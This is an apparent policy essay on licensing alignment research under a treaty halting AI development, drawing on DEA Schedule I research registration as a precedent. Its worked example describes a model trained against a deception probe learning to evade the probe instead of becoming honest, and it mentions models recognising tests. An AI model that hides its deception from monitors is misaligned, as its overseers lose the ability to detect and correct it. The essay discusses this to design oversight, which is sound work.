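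Under a blanket exemption, the company with the "honest agents" project could start training at once. An official who doubted the label would have to prove it wrong, probably after the model existed. To get a licence, the company would have to explain in advance why it needed each reward and how large a capability gain it expected. The regulator could then stop the project if the gain exceeded that estimate. The drawback is that licensing would also delay honest teams.

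The "controlled" category in Scher and colleagues' draft applies to a whole type of research and involves no decision about a particular team, so it is not quite a licence. Permitting a single project would probably require new treaty text, which the Executive Council could adopt by consensus.

### What a licence has to specify

| Question | A workable rule | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Alignment researchers judge the science, and security inspectors judge the risk of leaks | Most qualified experts have worked for the companies that apply |
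| By what criteria? | The design fits a stated safety question, and the expected capability gain is below a fixed cap | Nobody can predict the gain accurately |
| How much computing power? | One total for the project, including failed runs and comparison models | A tight budget produces results too weak to use |
| Where? | Ordinary laboratories for small runs, monitored facilities for large ones | Small groups can't get time at a monitored facility |
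| Who gets the results? | Named people; capability teams need separate permission | Staff who change teams remember what they learned |
| What can the team publish? | Safety findings by default; officials may hold back training recipes | Outsiders can't check a finding without the recipe |
| When does it expire? | After a year, or when the computing budget runs out | A long study stops while the team waits for renewal |
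| Who hears appeals? | A panel that took no part in the decision, by a fixed date | Secret evidence makes a refusal hard to challenge |

A licence can combine a purpose test with an effect test by applying them at different times. Before work starts, reviewers can compare a project's design with its stated purpose, much as the International Court of Justice did with Japan's whaling programme. They can measure the effect on capability once there are results, and stop the project if the effect exceeds the cap.

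The rule also has to specify what happens if the regulator doesn't answer. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a government to respond to another government's complaint within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days, but it sets no deadline for answering researchers' questions. An overstretched agency could halt research without deciding to if silence counted as refusal, while a company could swamp the agency with applications and wait if silence counted as approval. One compromise would be to treat silence as approval for projects below 10^22 FLOP and as refusal for larger ones.

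### Checks on a declared project

Hidden projects are the hardest part of enforcing a research ban. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) described verifying the ban as one of the plan's weak points. A licensed team is easier to check because it has told the authorities who it is and what it is doing. Of the 28 mechanisms in Scher's 2026 catalogue, 12 are for organisations that have declared themselves. He leaves open which research governments should restrict, so the catalogue can help inspectors check whether a team is keeping to its licence, but it can't help officials decide whether to grant one.

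The first useful check is for teams to register their research plans. Scher expects registration mainly to prevent accidental violations, but it also makes deliberate ones harder to excuse. If a registered team turns out to be doing restricted research, either officials misjudged the plan or the team evaded the process. He thinks automation could make reviewing these plans much faster than reviewing clinical trials.

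An AI model could then read the team's code, experiment logs and documents, and report only what bears on compliance, so inspectors wouldn't need to see trade secrets. Inspectors would have to make sure the model has access to all of this material and that nobody has tricked it. A licence would make the model's job easier, because it could compare the code with a registered plan instead of deciding from scratch whether an unfamiliar algorithm is restricted research.

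Full-time auditors are a stricter measure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Both versions of Article IX suggest auditors for projects that are hard to tell apart from restricted research, as a lot of alignment work is. The version on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, would also let authorities monitor researchers' whereabouts. A resident auditor makes sense at a company with thousands of staff, but a university group of four could share a visiting auditor with other groups.

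Scher also proposes tests for unexplained capability gains. Capabilities shouldn't rise much during a halt, so a sudden improvement suggests somebody has found more computing power or a better method. A licensed team could state the gain it expects, such as up to two points on a coding benchmark, and would have to explain a gain of six points. The larger gain wouldn't prove a violation, since developers can't reliably predict how a change in training will affect a model, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Scher treats such results only as a reason to investigate.

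Before publication, officials would check whether a paper revealed restricted methods, perhaps using automated classifiers to save time. Scher warns that governments could misuse such checks to suppress legitimate research. A public register of decisions, with reasons for each refusal, would make this misuse harder.

### New methods and the approved list

Under the draft, the Coalition Technical Body (CTB) keeps a list of approved methods for runs above 10^22 FLOP. The list is meant to catch a cheater who develops a better algorithm on a small secret cluster, then needs a large, monitored one to make full use of it. Inspectors at the large cluster would see that the algorithm isn't on the list.

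Alignment researchers also invent algorithms, and an honest team with a new algorithm would look just like the cheat. The list creates a circular problem too, because the CTB would want evidence that a method is safe in large runs before adding it, but the team couldn't do a large run with the method until the CTB had added it. Listing a method would permit more than the team needs, because every developer could then use it in an approved run, including those who wanted it for its capability effect.

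A licence could solve this by allowing a named team to use a named method on one model for a fixed number of runs. The method would stay off the general list of permitted methods. Inspectors could confirm that the team was running the approved code by comparing the digital fingerprint of the team's code with that of the approved version. A digital fingerprint is a short string computed from the code, and it changes if anyone edits the code.

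Licences would also make an unlisted method stronger evidence of cheating when the team has no licence for it. Suppose inspectors find 40 runs with unlisted methods in a year, two of them from secret projects. Without licensing, only 5% of the runs with unlisted methods would involve cheating. If 36 of the 38 honest runs were licensed, only four runs would lack a licence, and half of those would involve cheating.

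A cheat might also apply for a licence and present the secret method as safety research. Reviewers should therefore ask where a method came from. Scher suggests keeping a cryptographically signed record of an organisation's code, which auditors could examine later. An honest team's record would show months of failed attempts. A company with a finished method and no such history would need to explain how it developed the method.

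### One application from start to finish

Suppose a university group wants to know whether training against a deception probe makes a model more honest. The probe estimates from the model's internal activity how likely it is that the model is deceiving the user. The group plans to use reinforcement learning on a model with open weights, and to reward each answer with

R = r − λ · s

where r is the score from an existing reward model, s is the probe's estimate, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

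The model can avoid the penalty either by becoming more honest or through changes in its internal activity that stop the probe from detecting its deception. The probe's results alone can't show which has happened, as these invented figures illustrate.

| | Answers that deceive | Share the probe catches | Answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| After training, if the model is more honest | 2.2% | 90% | 2% |
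| After training, if it evades the probe | 20% | 10% | 2% |

The November version of Article VIII probably wouldn't restrict this research or other honesty training, but the book's version probably would. Under either version, the group can't do a run above 10^22 FLOP with an unlisted method, so it applies for a licence.

In each of the plan's three stages, the group trains two copies of a model, one with the penalty and one without. The model writes 16 answers to every question, and the FLOP figures cover both writing the answers and training on them.

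| Stage | Parameters | Questions | Tokens per answer | FLOP per copy | Rule on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 billion | 20,000 | 1,000 | 2.0 × 10^19 | Free |
| 2 | 70 billion | 100,000 | 2,000 | 1.8 × 10^21 | Free |
| 3 | 70 billion | 400,000 | 4,000 | 1.4 × 10^22 | Approval, monitoring and approved methods only |

All six runs together take 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 24 days on 16 H100s. The group asks for 4 × 10^22 to allow for failures.

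The reviewers first ask why the third stage needs 400,000 questions. The group answers that evasion may appear only after long training. The reviewers accept this, but if honesty has stopped improving by the end of the second stage and there is no sign of evasion, the group has to justify starting the third.

They also require a second probe, trained on different data, that the group never uses in the reward. If the first probe flags 2% of answers and the second still flags 15%, the model has probably learned to evade the first. Because training might defeat both probes, the group must also test the model on questions it has already shown it can answer correctly, and count how often it gives a false answer.

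Other conditions limit the capability effect. The group has to keep the existing reward model, so it can't use the honesty study as a pretext for introducing a better one. After each stage, it compares the two copies on coding and mathematics. If the copy trained with the penalty scores more than two points higher, the group stops and reports the result.

For the third stage, the group moves to a monitored facility, where the American and Chinese inspectors check the code against the licence. The licence also records how much deception the group expects to measure, so that the CTB doesn't pause the study over an expected result.

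The result determines what the group can publish. If the model became more honest, the group can publish the method and ask the CTB to add it to the general list. If the model learned to evade the probe, other researchers need to know that, because developers may be relying on similar probes. But officials could reasonably withhold the weights and exact training settings, which would show people how to build a model that hides deception from its monitors.

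A slow regulator could still ruin the project. If officials took 45 days to decide on each of the three stages separately, the group would wait 135 days to do 24 days of computing. With one licence for all three stages and clear conditions for moving between them, it would wait only once.

### Licences for research on Schedule I drugs

The United States already licenses research on drugs that it otherwise bans. Schedule I of the Controlled Substances Act covers drugs that the government considers to have a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, such as heroin, LSD and psilocybin. Scientists who want to study them must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

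The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the process in its report *Drug Control*. An applicant first needs approval from the state and from their own institution. The DEA checks that the application is complete and sends it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which judges the researcher's qualifications and the study's scientific merit. Meanwhile, DEA field staff inspect the building and check the backgrounds of everyone who will handle the drug. The DEA then decides whether to register the applicant. Registered researchers have to renew every year.

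AI regulators could copy this division of labour, in which one agency judges the science and another judges security. They could also learn from the complaints about it. A large university told GAO that it needed a separate registration for each building used in a single study. The DEA replied that moving drugs between buildings creates a security risk. Another organisation said the detailed requirements caused delays and did little to prevent misuse, but the DEA said the longest delays came from waiting for applicants to complete their paperwork. GAO interviewed only four organisations about this, so their experiences may not be typical.

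The National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), the government's own drug research institute, raised similar concerns when it told Congress that the rules can "deter or prevent scientists" from doing this work, Marijuana Moment reports. Researchers may have to register again just to change the quantity of a drug, and DEA field agents interpret the requirements differently. R Street Institute's *How a Drug’s Schedule I Status Restricts Research* quotes NIDA's director, Nora Volkow, making the same point about deterrence.

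The evidence from registration numbers is more mixed. In December 2017 the DEA had more than 590 researchers registered to study Schedule I drugs. GAO's figures for later years are counts of registrations, not people.

| Fiscal year | New registrations | New, for psilocybin | Active registrations | Active, for psilocybin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 153 | 4 | 693 | 32 |
| 2020 | 113 | 16 | 832 | 65 |
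| 2022 | 134 | 39 | 819 | 148 |
| 2023 (first half) | 71 | 28 | 842 | 181 |

New registrations for psilocybin rose almost tenfold between 2018 and 2022, although the drug stayed in Schedule I. A field can evidently grow under licensing once it attracts enough interest. But new registrations for all other Schedule I drugs fell from 149 to 95 over the same period. The figures don't show why, and they leave out everyone who never applied.

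Congress has tried to speed up the process twice. In 2022 the Medical Marijuana and Cannabidiol Research Expansion Act gave the DEA 60 days to approve a complete application for cannabis research or ask for more information, and let researchers make some changes to their studies without reapplying. The HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025 went further by letting scientists already registered for Schedule I or II research start a qualifying study 30 days after notifying the DEA, with no further approval, according to BrainFutures' *HALT Fentanyl FAQ* (2026). For other applicants, the DEA has 45 days to grant the registration or begin formal steps to refuse it. Colleagues at the same institution can work under one scientist's registration.

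The new law didn't immediately help researchers. The attorney general missed the 16 January 2026 deadline for issuing interim rules, according to Students for Sensible Drug Policy's *U.S. Attorney General Misses Legal Deadline to Issue HALT Fentanyl Research Guidelines* (2026). The group, which campaigns against drug prohibition, quotes a researcher who sent the required notice and never got a reply, but had also filed an ordinary application just in case. Local DEA officers seemed largely unfamiliar with the law.

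A research licence is also of little use if researchers can't get what they need to study. Until April 2026, registered researchers could get marijuana only from bulk manufacturers registered with the DEA. Mondaq's *DOJ Announces Controlled Substances Act Scheduling Changes For FDA-Approved Marijuana* (2026) explains that a new order also lets them use some state-licensed suppliers. Alignment researchers would have a similar problem if they held a licence but no company gave them access to its model.

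An AI regulator could adopt the deadlines, allow minor changes without a new application and cover several sites with one licence. It should be more careful about letting work begin automatically 30 days after a notice. If a drug laboratory loses a few grams of psilocybin, the harm is limited, but nobody can recall a training method once it has leaked. An automatic start would suit small experiments on open models much better than large training runs.

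### Large developers, rival governments and an international laboratory

Large AI companies could end up with most of the licences. They can afford specialists to write applications, and regulators would depend on their engineers for advice. A licence would also be worth more to them, since it might be the only legal way to do research that also improves their products. A fast route for existing licence holders, like the one in the HALT Fentanyl Act, would add to their advantage. A regulator could instead offer the fast route to any small project. It could also publish each applicant's predicted capability gain and the gain inspectors later measured, so that outsiders could see whether one company's safety projects repeatedly raised capability more than predicted.

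Governments would distrust each other's licences. If Washington alone decided which American projects were safety research, Beijing would suspect it of licensing capability work, and Washington would suspect the same of Beijing's licences for Chinese projects. Joint decisions would help, but they would give each side a veto. If each government independently approved 80% of honest applications, only 64% would pass both. With five governments on the Executive Council, only 33% would pass. Governments might also block each other's projects in retaliation.

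Sharing information could also discourage safety research. The draft requires the CTB to pass everything it receives to both the United States and China. This would reassure each government about the other's projects, but it would also give each the other's methods. The university group would lose little, since it works on an open model and hopes to publish. A company with a valuable new way to make its agents honest might decide not to apply, and then the research would not happen.

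Licensed projects could face stricter inspections than everyone else. The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, but the Executive Council has to approve each one by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. A licence could require the holder to accept unannounced visits from both countries' inspectors.

Governments could also confine the most dangerous licensed work to an international laboratory and keep the results there until both sides agreed to release them. Scientists from both countries would see the work, and no company would gain an advantage from it. The draft doesn't provide for such a laboratory, although the CTB would have its own facilities for testing models. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in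 peaceful work. A joint laboratory could likewise employ capability researchers who lost their jobs because of the halt.

But the laboratory would gather the methods most worth stealing in one place, and its staff could still leak what they remembered. A single management might also back a few favourite ideas and neglect the rest. Most important, a method that makes existing models safer does the public no good if it stays in the laboratory. Where research is done should therefore depend on how much harm a leak could do. A recipe for evading deception probes should be kept in the laboratory, but a way to make a customer-service model more honest can be developed elsewhere. The university group's experiment could produce either one, so its licence would have to let officials move the work into the laboratory partway through.
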